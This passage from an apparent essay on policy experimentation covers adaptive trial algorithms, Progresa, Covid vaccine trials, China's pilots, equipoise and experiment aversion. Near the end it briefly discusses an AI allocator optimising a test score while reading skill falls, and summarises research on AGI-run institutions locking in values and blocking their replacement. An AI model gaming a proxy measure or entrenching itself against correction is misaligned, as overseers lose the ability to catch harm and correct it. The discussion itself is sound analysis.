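where k is the number of options and γ (gamma) is the share of assignments that ignore past results. With γ = 0 this is Thompson sampling, and with γ = 1 it is an ordinary trial with equal groups. The Jordan trial used γ = 0.2 and four options, which gives an exploration floor of 5 percent for each. The algorithm calculated separate probabilities for 16 groups of people, defined by nationality, sex, education and work experience.

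The trial adjusted assignment according to whether people had a paid job six weeks later. None of the programmes had a significant effect on employment at that point, so most assignments stayed close to 25 percent for each option. But four months after the grant, cash had raised refugees' employment by 3.8 percentage points (70 percent) and their earnings by 65 percent. The information and the reminders also helped refugees after two months, but those effects had faded by the fourth. The Jordanians' employment and earnings did not improve.

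The six-week outcome therefore missed the trial's most important effect. In a simulation by Caria and colleagues, an algorithm guided by employment after two months could have doubled the employment gains of an ordinary trial. It would have had to wait longer before first adjusting assignment, and it could still have favoured a programme whose benefit was about to fade.

The mistake did little harm because the six-week results hardly favoured any option. If the reminders had seemed much better at six weeks, the algorithm could have reduced the share of refugees assigned to cash to its floor of five percent, or about 83 people. The standard error of their employment rate would have been about three points, almost as large as the effect of the cash. The floor would have preserved the cash group, but the group might have been too small to reveal the effect.

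### How shifting assignment distorts the results

An option that is assigned few people after a bad start tends to look worse than it is. Suppose two job programmes each give participants a 50 percent chance of finding work. A trial assigns 50 people to each programme, then assigns 90 of the next 100 to the leading programme and 10 to the other. In the first batch, the leader's success rate will typically be about 54 percent and the other's about 46 percent, just by chance.

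New participants pull both averages back towards 50 percent, but the leading programme gets nine times as many of them. Its final average is about 51.4 percent, and the other programme's is about 46.7 percent. Both programmes are equally likely to fall behind, so over many such trials each programme's estimate averages 49 percent, one point too low.

Weighting each result by the inverse of its chance of assignment removes this bias. Here it gives the two batches equal weight, and the averages become 52 and 48 percent. The trailing programme still looks worse in any single trial, but each programme's estimate now averages 50 over many trials. The trailing programme's estimate also becomes less precise, with its standard error rising from about 6.5 to 8.7 points, because half of the estimate depends on only ten people.

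The floor in Jordan kept such weighting possible, and Caria and colleagues prove that with a floor, even simple averages are unbiased in large samples.

A change in conditions distorts pooled averages, as the easier reading test did, and it does more damage when an algorithm uses them to assign people. Suppose a larger trial assigns 500 people to each of two equally good programmes, and 62 percent of one group and 58 percent of the other find work. Thompson sampling then assigns 90 percent of the next 1,000 people to the leading programme. If the true rate stays at 60 percent for both, the leader's measured advantage shrinks, and its share of the third batch falls to about 84 percent.

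Now suppose the economy improves, so that 70 percent of the second batch find work on either programme. The leader has 900 of these participants and the other programme only 100, so their overall averages become 67 and 60 percent. Thompson sampling then assigns 99.9 percent of the third batch to the leader, even though its original four-point lead was due to chance and grew only because a larger share of its participants looked for work in the better economy.

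Comparing people only with others in the same batch avoids this mistake, since both programmes have a rate of 70 percent in the second batch. The comparison is imprecise if one programme has few people, so Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green (2021) propose keeping the comparison group about as large as the group on the leading option. If these two groups have equal shares in every batch, a change in the economy affects both averages equally. The drawback is that more participants stay on the existing policy.

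### From people to communities

Kasy and Sautmann assume that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome. That is reasonable for a phone call, but job-search help may move jobs from one person to another. Suppose 100 people receive cash and 100 do not, and four recipients take jobs that would otherwise have gone to people without cash. The trial would show employment eight percentage points higher among recipients, even though total employment had not changed. Detecting this would require comparing whole towns or regions.

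An authority that assigns policies to communities but treats individuals as independent trials would also shift far too fast. If the authority with the twelve towns analyzed its 6,000 pupils' first-year results this way, it would calculate a 99 percent chance that tutoring is better, instead of 84 percent, and Thompson sampling would assign almost every town to tutoring. Kasy and Sautmann's simulations leave out the clustering of individuals within communities for simplicity, so the gains they report may not carry over to trials that assign whole communities.

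The number of batches is another obstacle. The Indian trial ran 17 batches in about five weeks, but an authority that waits for annual test scores would need 17 years to run as many. By then the pupils, the test and the policies would probably have changed.

In all these trials, new people kept arriving and each received one treatment, but an authority has the same twelve towns every year. If its algorithm moves a town from the longer day to tutoring, that town's next scores reflect the old timetable, the new tutors and the disruption of the change. An authority that reassigns towns every year may therefore never see what either policy achieves once schools have learned to use it.

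## Policy rollouts that lost or distorted their comparison groups

Governments rarely let an algorithm move communities between policies. More often, they introduce a policy in some places and later extend it to the rest, so they have a comparison group only until the extension is complete. Mexico's Progresa programme and the Covid-19 vaccine trials both lost their comparison groups in this way, while the comparisons in China's policy pilots could mislead. These cases don't show what would have happened if the organisers had kept the groups or chosen them better, but each left some questions that are now hard to answer.

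### Progresa's eighteen months

Progresa began in 1997 and paid mothers in poor Mexican villages if their children attended school and the family went for health check-ups. The government could not reach every village at once, so it used the delay to run an experiment. In May 1998, payments began in 320 villages chosen at random from 506 (Araujo and Macours, 2021, *Education, Income and Mobility*). The other 186 were the comparison group.

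The plan was to keep that group for two years, but the government brought it into the programme early under political pressure, according to *The Role of Public Nutrition Research Organizations in the Construction, Implementation and Evaluation of Evidence-Based Nutrition Policy*. Payments there began in November 1999, after 18 months. By then, the experiment had shown that young children in the early villages were taller and less often anaemic. Children due to start secondary school gained about two thirds of a year of schooling.

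From then on, every village in the experiment had the programme, so in 2003 the evaluators added 151 communities that had not yet joined. *Oportunidades Program Participation and Body Mass Index, Blood Pressure, and Self-Reported Health* explains that they chose these by propensity score matching. This method uses measured characteristics, such as housing and services, to estimate how likely each community was to be in the programme, and then pairs communities with similar estimates. *The Impact of the PROGRESA/Oportunidades Conditional Cash Transfer Program on Health* (Behrman and Parker, 2011) uses the new group to make three comparisons for people aged 50 or over at the start.

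| Villages compared in 2003 | Difference in time on the programme | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Early and late | 1.5 years | Random assignment |
| Late and new | 4 years | Matching |
| Early and new | 5.5 years | Matching |

Several measures of health improved, mostly among women, and the improvements were larger where the difference in exposure was longer. A real effect would produce that pattern, but both longer comparisons use the same new villages. If those villages were less healthy for some unmeasured reason, both estimates would be too high. Matching cannot rule this out, and people in the new villages had to recall what their households had been like in 1997. In 2004 the programme enrolled these villages as well, so the second comparison group lasted about a year.

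The World Bank's *Weekly links September 15* cites a survey that counted more than 100 papers and at least 787 hypotheses tested on data from the original Progresa experiment. If the programme had affected nothing, tests at the usual 5 percent level would still have produced about 39 false positives. The effects on health and education remain statistically significant after a correction for this, but some results about gender and family size do not.

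### Twenty years later

Araujo and Macours went back to the experiment in 2017, when people in the early villages had been eligible for about 20 years and those in the late villages for 18.5. They identified two groups of children for whom the 18-month difference might have mattered most: those born between 1997 and 1999, and those finishing primary school when payments began.

For the older group, when the grant arrived could decide whether they continued their education. In July 1998, children in early villages could enrol in secondary school with a grant, while children of the same age in late villages had to decide whether to enrol without one. Many in the late villages had already left school by the time the grant arrived.

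In their early thirties, the older group from the early villages had 0.3 to 0.4 more years of schooling than their counterparts from the late villages. They earned 16 percent more, had their first child about half a year later and were more likely to have moved to the United States. The younger group had also gained some schooling. Many were still studying, so Araujo and Macours asked what they expected to earn. Those from the early villages expected 8 percent more.

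These results have a causal interpretation because chance decided which villages started first. But if f(e) is the average effect of e years on the programme, the comparison estimates

f(20) − f(18.5)

and not f(20), the effect of having the programme rather than never having it. A difference of zero would not mean that Progresa had failed. If its benefits levelled off after ten years, f(20) and f(18.5) would be equal however large the benefits were.

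We also cannot scale the result up to longer periods of payments, because these 18 months fell when many children were deciding whether to leave school. Siblings at other stages gained less, and those who were older or further ahead gained nothing. If 18 months of payments added 0.35 years of schooling, multiplying would give an implausible gain of almost five years from two decades of payments.

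Araujo and Macours obtained information on 93 percent of the people they looked for, even though only a third of the older group still lived in their home village. They interviewed half in person and 35 percent by phone, and asked relatives about another 8 percent. They left out 47 villages in areas that had become too dangerous to visit, in about the same proportion from the early and late groups.

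Earlier follow-ups had lost far more people. In the 2007 survey, researchers made only limited efforts to find those who had left, and they lost up to 60 percent of the older group. This matters because moving away is one of the programme's effects. If extra schooling helps people find better jobs in a city, a survey of those who stayed misses much of the benefit.

*Do CCTs Improve Employment and Earnings in the Very Long-Term?* (Kugler and Rojas, 2018) used up to 17 years of data to compare people who had been eligible for different lengths of time because of their age and village. Seven years of exposure was associated with almost three more years of education and a 37-percentage-point higher chance of having a job. However, the administrative records for the later years covered only people who still lived in their original household, and only while that household remained in the programme.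 Araujo and Macours calculate that this restriction excludes more than 95 percent of the original sample, probably including many of those whose lives had changed most.

*Do Conditional Cash Transfers Improve Economic Outcomes in the Next Generation?* (Parker and Vogl, 2023) uses the national census instead of the 506 villages. It compares people who were in primary school in 1997 with slightly older people for whom the grants came too late, then tests whether the gap between these age groups was wider in municipalities that joined in large numbers by 1999 than in those that mostly joined between 2000 and 2005. This method is called difference-in-differences. If younger women had three more years of schooling than older women in the early municipalities, but only two more in the late ones, the estimated effect of Progresa would be one year of schooling.

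Women young enough to benefit from full early coverage completed 1 to 1.6 more grades, and their earnings rose by about 40 percent of the average. The estimates for men were smaller and hard to separate from earlier trends.

These figures come closer than the 20-year experiment to measuring the whole programme's effect, but they assume that, without Progresa, the gap between the age groups would have changed in the same way in early and late municipalities. Randomisation would have made this assumption unnecessary. It could be wrong because the poorest places tended to join first and might have been catching up anyway. Parker and Vogl checked this against a census from seven years before the rollout and found that earlier trends could not explain the results for women. The census data also leave out people who had moved abroad, and the sample contained 16 percent fewer men than women.

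A smaller programme in Honduras kept its comparison group because it ran for five years and never expanded to the municipalities without payments. *Experimental Long-Term Effects of Early-Childhood and School-Age Exposure* (Molina Millán, Macours and colleagues, 2020) could therefore use the original random assignment 13 years after the programme began. According to Parker and Vogl's summary, the programme increased schooling for both sexes and had mostly insignificant effects on work. This is experimental evidence of long-term effects, which the Mexican experiment could no longer provide, but it comes from a shorter programme in another country. It also doesn't show whether Mexico would have changed anything if its comparison group had lasted.

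### What differences in timing can still show

Economists call a rollout like Progresa's "staggered adoption." Communities still waiting for the policy show what happens without it. After the last one adopts it, every community has the policy, though for different lengths of time. Any effect that is the same in all of them cannot then be distinguished from the effect of a good or bad year.

Differences in timing can still show how a policy's effect changes over time. In the earlier example, policy A raises employment by three points at first, but nine years after adoption employment falls to five points below its original level. Suppose ten communities adopt A in year 3 and the other ten in year 5. The first ten are three points ahead in years 3 and 4, level with the others from year 5 to year 11, and eight points behind in years 12 and 13. The two groups are level again from year 14, because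 all twenty communities then suffer the harm.

An authority that kept these records could reconstruct the full effect in steps of two years:

- In year 4, communities that have used A for one year are three points ahead of those without it.
- In year 6, communities that have used A for three years are level with those that have used it for one. The same holds for five years against three in year 8, and for seven against five in year 10.
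- In year 12, communities that have used A for nine years are eight points behind those that have used it for seven.

The sum is 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 8 = −5, which is A's true effect after nine years. The recession in year 12 hits both groups, so it does not distort the sum.

This chain of comparisons works only if A has the same effect after a given number of years, regardless of who adopts it or when. Errors also accumulate, so if each of the five comparisons has an independent standard error of 0.9 points, their sum has a standard error of about two points. Reaching 20 years in Progresa's 18-month steps would take about 13 comparisons, but nobody surveyed the villages between 2007 and 2017. The chain would also treat 18 months of payments to a baby as equivalent to 18 months at the end of primary school.

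Standard methods can give wrong estimates if they use early adopters of a policy as the comparison group for late ones. Suppose a policy adds one point to an outcome in its first year and another point every year after that. When a second group adopts it in year 6, that group's outcome rises by one point, but the first group's outcome also rises by one point that year. The difference between the two changes is zero, as if the policy had no effect. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing new adopters only with communities that have not yet adopted the policy, but no such communities remain after a full rollout.

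A cash transfer programme in Nicaragua swapped its groups in 2003. Parker and Vogl describe how some of its 42 communities received payments from 2000 to 2003 and the rest from 2003 to 2005. Ten years after the programme began, men from the early communities who had been 9 to 12 years old at the start had more schooling and higher incomes than their counterparts from the later communities. Since both groups had received payments, the difference shows that timing mattered, but not how much either group gained from the programme.

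### Vaccine trials after authorisation

The Covid-19 vaccine trials lost their comparison groups within months, because the vaccines worked. In December 2020, American regulators authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech based on a trial with about 44,000 people. After a median follow-up of two months, 162 people in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group had fallen ill with Covid-19. The companies then offered the vaccine to the placebo group, as Moderna did in its trial. Many of these people could soon have got a vaccine elsewhere, so the companies might not have kept the group for long even if they had withheld the vaccine.

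Pfizer's placebo group lasted long enough to show that protection was weakening, from about 96 percent in the first two months to 84 percent after four, but not long enough to show how much remained after a year or against later variants. To measure that, researchers had to compare vaccinated people with people who had chosen not to be vaccinated, who might differ in health, caution or willingness to take a test. Researchers would also have had no randomised comparison group for assessing a side effect that took two years to develop.

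In Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine trial, placebo recipients who were later vaccinated got the vaccine about five months after the original vaccine group, on average, so comparing the two groups still gave some evidence of how long protection lasted. In July and August 2021, the original vaccine group fell ill at a rate of 77 per 1,000 person-years, compared with 49 among the former placebo recipients. This suggests that protection had declined, but by then people knew when they had been vaccinated and could have behaved differently as a result.

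A blinded crossover design avoids that problem. Everyone returns for a second course of injections, in which the placebo group gets the vaccine and the vaccine group gets a placebo. By the end, everyone has been vaccinated, but neither the participants nor their doctors know who was vaccinated first. Novavax used this design in its trials in 2021.

Suppose a trial has two equally large groups, one vaccinated first and the other later, at the crossover. Some months after the crossover, 30 people in the first group and ten in the second fall ill. If a recent vaccination prevents 90 percent of cases, as it did in the placebo phase, the second group would have had 100 cases without a vaccine. The first group would have had 100 too, so the older vaccinations prevented 70 of them, an efficacy of 70 percent.

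The ratio of 30 to ten comes from a randomised comparison, but the 90 percent efficacy of recent vaccination is now an assumption. If a new variant has reduced that efficacy to 80 percent, the ten cases imply only 50 without a vaccine, and the older vaccinations are 40 percent effective. A blinded crossover can reliably show that protection fades, but how much remains is less certain.

The crossover helps less with detecting late side effects. If a harm always appeared a year after vaccination and the groups crossed over after six months, the group vaccinated first would show it six months before the other, and researchers would have that time to detect the difference. A harm that arose soon after the injection and lasted would look the same in both groups after the crossover.

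### China's pilots

China pilots policies in selected provinces, cities or counties. Unlike the late villages in Mexico, places outside a pilot can remain without the policy until the government decides whether to adopt it nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020. About 46 percent did not lead to a national policy, so the pilots were more than a formality.

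In 80.7 percent of the experiments, the pilot sites were richer on average than the places left out. The carbon trading pilots, for example, included Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Random selection would produce richer pilot sites about half the time. The difference was statistically significant at the 10 percent level in about half of the experiments, compared with about a tenth expected by chance.

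The government could have had good reasons to start in rich places. Their administrations may be more capable, which would matter most for complicated policies, but Wang and Yang find slightly less selection when several ministries had to work together. The government might also have used some pilots to demonstrate a policy it had already chosen, but selection was stronger for policies without a timetable for national adoption, where it presumably had more to learn.

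Officials' careers explain part of the pattern. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22 percent more likely to be promoted, and those with the best promotion prospects joined more experiments. Ministers also favoured provinces where they had once worked, which received 29 percent more experiments. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the selection to such incentives. The central government also tended to avoid places with recent unrest.

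Local leaders then worked to make the pilots succeed. Counties raised spending in the relevant area by about 5 percent during an experiment, and by more if their leaders had strong hopes of promotion. When a policy became national, counties that had not taken part in the pilot made no such increase.

An analyst can allow for the wealth of pilot sites by measuring how much their outcomes change, or by comparing them with equally rich places. That corrects for the fact that rich places do better anyway, but not for a policy that works better in them. Suppose a reform adds four points in rich counties and subtracts two in poor ones, and extra spending during the pilot adds one more point. A pilot in eight rich and two poor counties would show an average gain of

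0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−2) + 1 = 3.8 points

If half the country's counties are rich and half are poor, the national gain without the extra spending is only one point. Even a perfect comparison group would not reveal this, because 3.8 points is the true result for those ten counties under those conditions.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the 74 percent drop matches Wang and Yang's estimate of how much policies' effects on local economic growth fell, on average, when the policies moved beyond their pilot sites. The places that gained most from national adoption resembled the pilot sites in wealth or in their leaders' ambitions.

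The central government apparently allowed for these distortions only in part. Wang and Yang looked for chance events unrelated to the policy on trial. Some counties received more money from land sales because interest rates changed and their terrain was easy to build on. If such a windfall doubled a pilot county's land revenue, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national. If a change of leadership during the pilot brought in someone with markedly stronger career incentives, the chance rose by 7.1 points. In the journal version, Wang and Yang (2025) conclude that the central government is "not fully sophisticated" in interpreting the results.

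A trial of county finance reform gave a fuller picture once it included poorer counties. Starting in 2003, the central government let provinces deal directly with selected counties, bypassing the prefectures in between. The first counties were much richer than the rest, but by 2007 the new ones were poorer. Richer counties grew faster under the reform and poorer ones did worse, and Wang and Yang project an average effect of about zero nationwide. If the government had decided after the first two years, it would have seen mainly the counties that gained. The trial ended in 2015 without national adoption.

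China's local policies have since become less varied. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) traced policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that about 80 percent of new ideas began with local governments. After 2013, each central directive spread to almost three times as many prefectures as before, and local governments became twice as likely to copy the text word for word. Promotion came to depend more on complying quickly, and innovating no longer improved an official's chances.

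Top-down industrial policies fitted local industries 18 to 22 percent less well. Under central mandates, even provinces with little wind built wind farms. Central direction can help, because officials competing for promotion are reluctant to adopt a rival's good idea, but Luo and colleagues estimate that the harm from centralisation was more than four times the benefit.

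## Arguments over assigning communities to an apparently worse policy

Mexico's government could not have reached every village at once, so the late villages lost little by serving as a comparison group. An exploration floor is harder to defend, because the allocator could give every town the policy it believes is best and chooses not to. If tutoring really is three points better, that choice causes 15 more pupils a year to miss the reading standard in each town that keeps the longer school day. Parents there can object that the authority is giving their children what it believes is worse schooling for the benefit of other people's children.

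### When experts disagree

Medical ethics has a long-standing answer to this objection. Doctors may assign treatments at random if there is equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which is better. *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) distinguishes two versions of this rule. Theoretical equipoise requires the evidence for both treatments to be exactly balanced, so the first pair of results can end it. The twelve towns would no longer meet this standard after one year, when tutoring has an 84 percent chance of being better.

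Under the principle of clinical equipoise, a doctor may strongly prefer one treatment and still run a trial, as long as competent colleagues prefer the other. The trial must have a realistic chance of settling the dispute, and it must stop once no open-minded expert who knew the results would still favour the losing treatment.

Clinical equipoise would still hold after the towns' first-year results, since a three-point lead with a standard error of three points would convince few experts. It could also hold after much stronger evidence. Freedman counts unresolved side effects as a reason for continued disagreement, so experts who agree that a job subsidy helps at first might still disagree about its effects after nine years. That disagreement would justify keeping three of the twenty communities on policy B.

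Suppose that after ten years every expert agrees that tutoring is better, but the authority wants two towns to keep the longer day as a permanent comparison group, so that it can explain any future fall in scores. Clinical equipoise can't justify this arrangement, because the experts have no dispute left to settle. Clinical equipoise may also conflict with the break-even rule, which can favour keeping communities on a policy that has only a 2 percent chance of being better, because perhaps no expert would still support a policy at those odds.

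Freedman also holds that patients may refuse to take part, and that a doctor who strongly prefers one treatment may have to tell them so. A town council can refuse on behalf of its residents, but a family that disagrees with the council usually has to accept the decision or move. Families face the same choice with any school policy, including tutoring.

### Berry and Ware on the newborn trials

The Harvard trial of ECMO, the artificial-lung treatment for newborns, divided statisticians over whether disagreement among experts is enough to justify a trial. Berry (1989), in *Comment*, argued that the trial should never have taken place, because the evidence already favoured ECMO. Experts rarely agree completely, so by Freedman's standard another trial would have been ethical even after Harvard's results. In Berry's view, a minority opinion does not entitle doctors to give a treatment they think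 is bad.

Harvard's doctors disagreed about ECMO. According to teaching slides from the NIH, the American medical research agency, the newborn specialists on the seventh floor opposed it and had never offered it. The surgeons and anaesthetists on the fifth floor favoured it and had used it for newborns with another condition.

Berry would have told parents everything and let them choose. Most or all would have chosen ECMO, which would have left little new evidence about standard care. Researchers could have used records of earlier patients instead, and in future they could use a national database. If those records were not enough, Berry thought researchers would have to accept the limited evidence they had.

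In *Rejoinder*, Ware (1989) replied that in 1986 the Harvard team was not convinced that ECMO was even as good as standard care, and feared that it caused brain haemorrhages. Ware did not want such scanty evidence to decide the treatment of hundreds or thousands of later patients. Records can mislead because doctors may pick patients with better prospects for a new treatment, even if they can't say how they recognise them. Early heart bypass studies that lacked proper comparison groups had exaggerated the surgery's benefits.

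Yet Ware's team would not go as far as clinical equipoise might have allowed. During the second phase, when every infant received ECMO, the team asked two newborn specialists and two statisticians to review the trial. The reviewers advised the team to resume randomising, but it refused. Ware concluded that clinical equipoise does not fully resolve the conflict between treating each patient as well as possible and learning how to treat future patients.

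The team's approach to consent is the hardest part to defend. Ware says the doctors withheld information about the trial from parents whose infants received standard care. They wanted to spare these parents more distress, and the hospitals offered ECMO for this condition only within the trial. Ware admits that this conflicted with being open with families. Berry asks how it could be ethical to hide a treatment that might save a child's life.

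Later evidence supported each side on a different point. ECMO was better, as Berry believed, but standard care was less deadly than the old records had suggested. Berry's alternative of relying on old records would work less well for communities. If every town chose tutoring, old records could not show what the longer day would achieve under this year's conditions.

Berry's objection is also weaker when the stakes are lower. Berry accepted balanced random assignment in some trials, but not "when the end point is serious, such as death". A two-point difference in reading scores might therefore be acceptable, but a difference in infant mortality would not. Berry added that only society at large, not a group of researchers, could approve such a sacrifice, though Berry would have voted against it. A legislature has a better claim to speak for society than a hospital does.

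### Who bears the burden

A majority can easily approve an experiment that burdens only a minority. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows how an algorithm can impose such a burden without anyone intending it. In the paper's example, an algorithm directs drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95 percent of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95 percent can reach only the bottom bridge and 5 percent can use either, so one driver in 400 has a choice.

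An optimistic algorithm soon has far more results for the top bridge, so it sends the minority, who can use either bridge, over the bottom one to learn more about it. If the top bridge is faster, they lose time because of the majority's presence. If the algorithm had served only the minority, it would have had fewer results for the top bridge and would have sent them over that one. If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's presence helps them.

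Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always do about as well for the minority as the better of these two arrangements. The losses in the proof are small. With a million drivers, the 2,500 who have a choice lose at most a thousandth of a success each. But every loss falls on them, and the same could happen in policy. If an authority can direct only the towns that depend on its funding, those towns will bear all the losses from exploration.

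The problem nearly disappears if communities vary enough and the results of one option help predict those of others. A greedy rule then does almost as well for the minority as any other algorithm.

### Public attitudes to experiments

People may object to an experiment even if they would accept either of the policies it compares. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 people, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In the first study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. One group of participants read that the director had it printed on every doctor's badge, another that the director put it on posters, and a third that the director randomly assigned patients to one of the two methods. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were 3.93 for badges, 4.35 for posters and 2.74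 for the experiment.

The table gives the share of participants who considered a decision inappropriate in three other cases. Each person judged only one decision.

| Subject | Policy A for everyone | Policy B for everyone | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief of extreme poverty | 24% | 11% | 35% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12% | 28% | 32% |
| Basic income | 21% | 19% | 22% |

In the four studies where Meyer and colleagues analysed comments, 18 percent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although nobody had asked the people affected by those policies either. Healthcare professionals reacted much like the public.

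Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *The Minimum Mean Paradox*, replied that such results can appear even if nobody dislikes experiments. Their *Experimentation Aversion* (2019) explains why. Suppose 30 percent of people cannot eat dairy and another 30 percent cannot eat peanuts. A dessert containing just one of these ingredients is unacceptable to 30 percent, but a random choice between the two desserts is unacceptable to 60 percent. A fair test should therefore compare the experiment with whichever policy each person likes less.

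Each participant had rated only one policy, so Dietvorst and colleagues paired ratings from different people and used a new survey to estimate how closely one person's ratings of the two policies would agree. Across seven of the nine topics, the experiment's average rating was 3.48 and the less-liked policy's was 3.44, so the aversion had disappeared. They did not reanalyse the checklist studies, but argued that only the experiment in those studies made the director seem to withhold a life-saving reminder for no stated reason.

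Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment lower than whichever policy they liked less. Across all five, 24 percent of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. However, 37 percent ranked the experiment best of the three decisions.

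Researchers still disagree about how general this aversion is. Mazar and colleagues replicated it when they repeated an original study, but six studies with altered scenarios led them to call it neither generalizable nor robust. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) questions that conclusion because the new scenarios differed from the original in several ways.

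An exploration floor would probably meet more opposition than these experiments did. The surveys mostly compared policies when nobody knew which was better, whereas under a floor the authority assigns some towns a policy it considers worse. Rethinking Clinical Trials, an American programme on medical research, suggests telling patients that nobody knows which treatment is better and asking for their help in finding out. An authority could honestly say this after the first year of the reading pilot, but not once it was confident that tutoring was better.

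### Less coercive arrangements

Some councils may want to keep the policy that the authority considers worse, and letting them do so requires no coercion. But suppose 20 of 200 towns choose the longer day, and their schools would score three points above the others if every town had the same policy. If tutoring is two points better, the longer-day towns will still score one point higher than the rest.

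The authority can reduce this bias by asking about preferences first and drawing lots afterwards. *Who Reads Criticism Matters* describes such a design for news stories, in which people say which story they would choose and then receive one at random. If 40 towns would accept either policy, the authority could assign 20 of them to each. The comparison would be fair, but its results would apply only to towns like those 40. Meyer and colleagues suspect that volunteers are often keener on research than other people, which may be one reason promising results shrink when a policy reaches everyone.

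If a lottery sets the order of adoption, every town eventually gets the new policy and each has the same chance of going first. As in Mexico, the comparison group lasts only until the last town adopts. Towns that know their turn is coming may also put off hiring or repairs, which would make the new policy look better than it is.

A lottery can also decide which towns stay on the old policy for longer. If councils vote on this before the draw, none of them knows whether it will be held back. In the example of 200 communities, holding back 20 for ten years yields an average expected gain of 3.8 points per community if the old policy has a 5 percent chance of being five points better. Every council might therefore agree before the draw. Afterwards, each of the 20 communities can expect to lose about 16 points over the ten years, so there is still a case for compensating them even if the draw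 was fair.

Rotation spreads the burden more evenly. If a different 20 of the 200 towns used the longer day each year, every town would take one turn in ten years. But one year may show little more than the disruption of changing the timetable, and with three-year turns it would take 30 years to include every town. Late effects would also be counted in the wrong group, because young people who skipped further study under the job subsidy would still have trouble changing jobs after their community returned to B.

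Compensation can make a community willing to stay on the policy, but the money may change its results. If a town spends the payment on extra teachers who raise reading scores by a point, the longer day will seem a point better than it is. To avoid this, the authority could pay for something unrelated to reading, such as road repairs, or give the same payment to a matching group of tutoring towns. Poor towns are more likely to accept compensation, so a voluntary scheme could still concentrate the burden on them.

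A right to leave lets towns escape a failing policy, but the towns that leave may differ from those that stay. Suppose ten of the 20 longer-day towns score 66 and ten score 58, an average of 62, while the tutoring towns average 64. If the ten weaker towns switch to tutoring, the remaining longer-day towns average 66, two points more than the original tutoring towns, and the worse policy looks better.

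The authority can avoid this mistake by counting every town in the group to which it was first assigned. If tutoring raises the ten weaker towns from 58 to 60, the group assigned to the longer day averages 63, one point below the tutoring group. Since only half the towns assigned to the longer day kept it, dividing the one-point gap by one half gives the true difference of two points. This correction assumes that tutoring has the same effect in towns that stay as in towns that leave, and it doubles the standard error. It is impossible if every town leaves, because both groups then receive tutoring.

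### An AI that measures the wrong thing

Even a fair and voluntary comparison is little use if the allocator measures the wrong outcome. Suppose an AI judges reading policies by a standard test. Tutors drill pupils on test questions, so the share who pass rises by three percentage points, but the share who can follow a long article falls by two. Comparing the policies for more years or in more towns would make the AI more certain of the gain without revealing the loss.

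The Harvard trial was similarly limited because its stopping rule counted only deaths, although the doctors also feared brain damage. The outside reviewers advised more randomisation partly because of possible long-term harm. The doctors followed the survivors, but only six of them had received standard care.

Other people therefore need to judge some of the outcomes. Inspectors could set reading tasks that the AI did not choose, parents could rate the schools, and researchers could keep detailed records for later generations to assess by their own standards. They would still need a comparison group to tell whether tutoring caused the decline in reading long articles.

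These judges must also form their opinions independently. If inspectors rely on the same AI to mark pupils' work, they may all repeat its mistakes. Clinical equipoise has the same weakness, because experts who all consult one AI may agree before the evidence justifies it.

### Values that last

An AI could preserve a mistaken measure for much longer than any government has lasted. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

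Digital copies with error correction would preserve an institution's values exactly. AI systems would do the institution's work in place of people, who have other desires. If a system's values might have drifted, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original or take a majority vote among many systems. If most of the world's economic and military powers supported it, the institution could also stop rivals from replacing it. Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and their argument holds only if AI can be made to pursue its intended goals.

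Some of these safeguards would prevent exploration. A majority vote removes random deviations, but in March's simulations an organization improved its beliefs by learning from members who deviated. Finnveden and colleagues note that an extremely cautious institution could end progress in philosophy by blocking all reasoning that might change its values. But an institution this stable could also protect variety by preserving democratic decision-making, or by keeping an exploration floor in place when a government wants to abolish it to save money.

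There are arguments for and against keeping different values among those who hold power. Suppose one person in 10,000 has an important moral insight. If 100 people chosen at random hold power, there is about a 1 percent chance that at least one of them has it. If 100,000 do, at least one almost certainly has it. People with different values can also challenge one another and find bargains that suit them all, whereas a single ruler may hear only from people who depend on the ruler's favour.

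Diversity also makes conflict more likely and increases the chance that someone with power wants to destroy what others value. If one person in a million wants to do this, a group of 100 has a 0.01 percent chance of including such a person, and a group of 100,000 has about a 10 percent chance. The best group size depends on how common both kinds of people are, which nobody knows, and on how much damage one person could do. People who seize power together may have much more similar values than people chosen at random.

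The danger is smaller when communities vary only their local policies, because a town with an unusual reading programme cannot ruin the others.

### Prediction instead of comparison

If an AI could predict what the longer day would achieve, no town would need to keep it just to provide evidence. A capable AI could draw on every published study of school hours and on detailed records of every pupil, but it would still need a reason to think that those data show what the longer day would do in these towns now. Tutoring could give the same results whether it or the longer day is the better policy. To tell from those results which is better, the AI would need further knowledge of how the two policies are related, which greater intelligence cannot supply by itself.

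Results from other countries or a well-tested theory of how children learn to read might provide that knowledge, but only if they applied to these towns. The tutoring results alone might not show whether they did.

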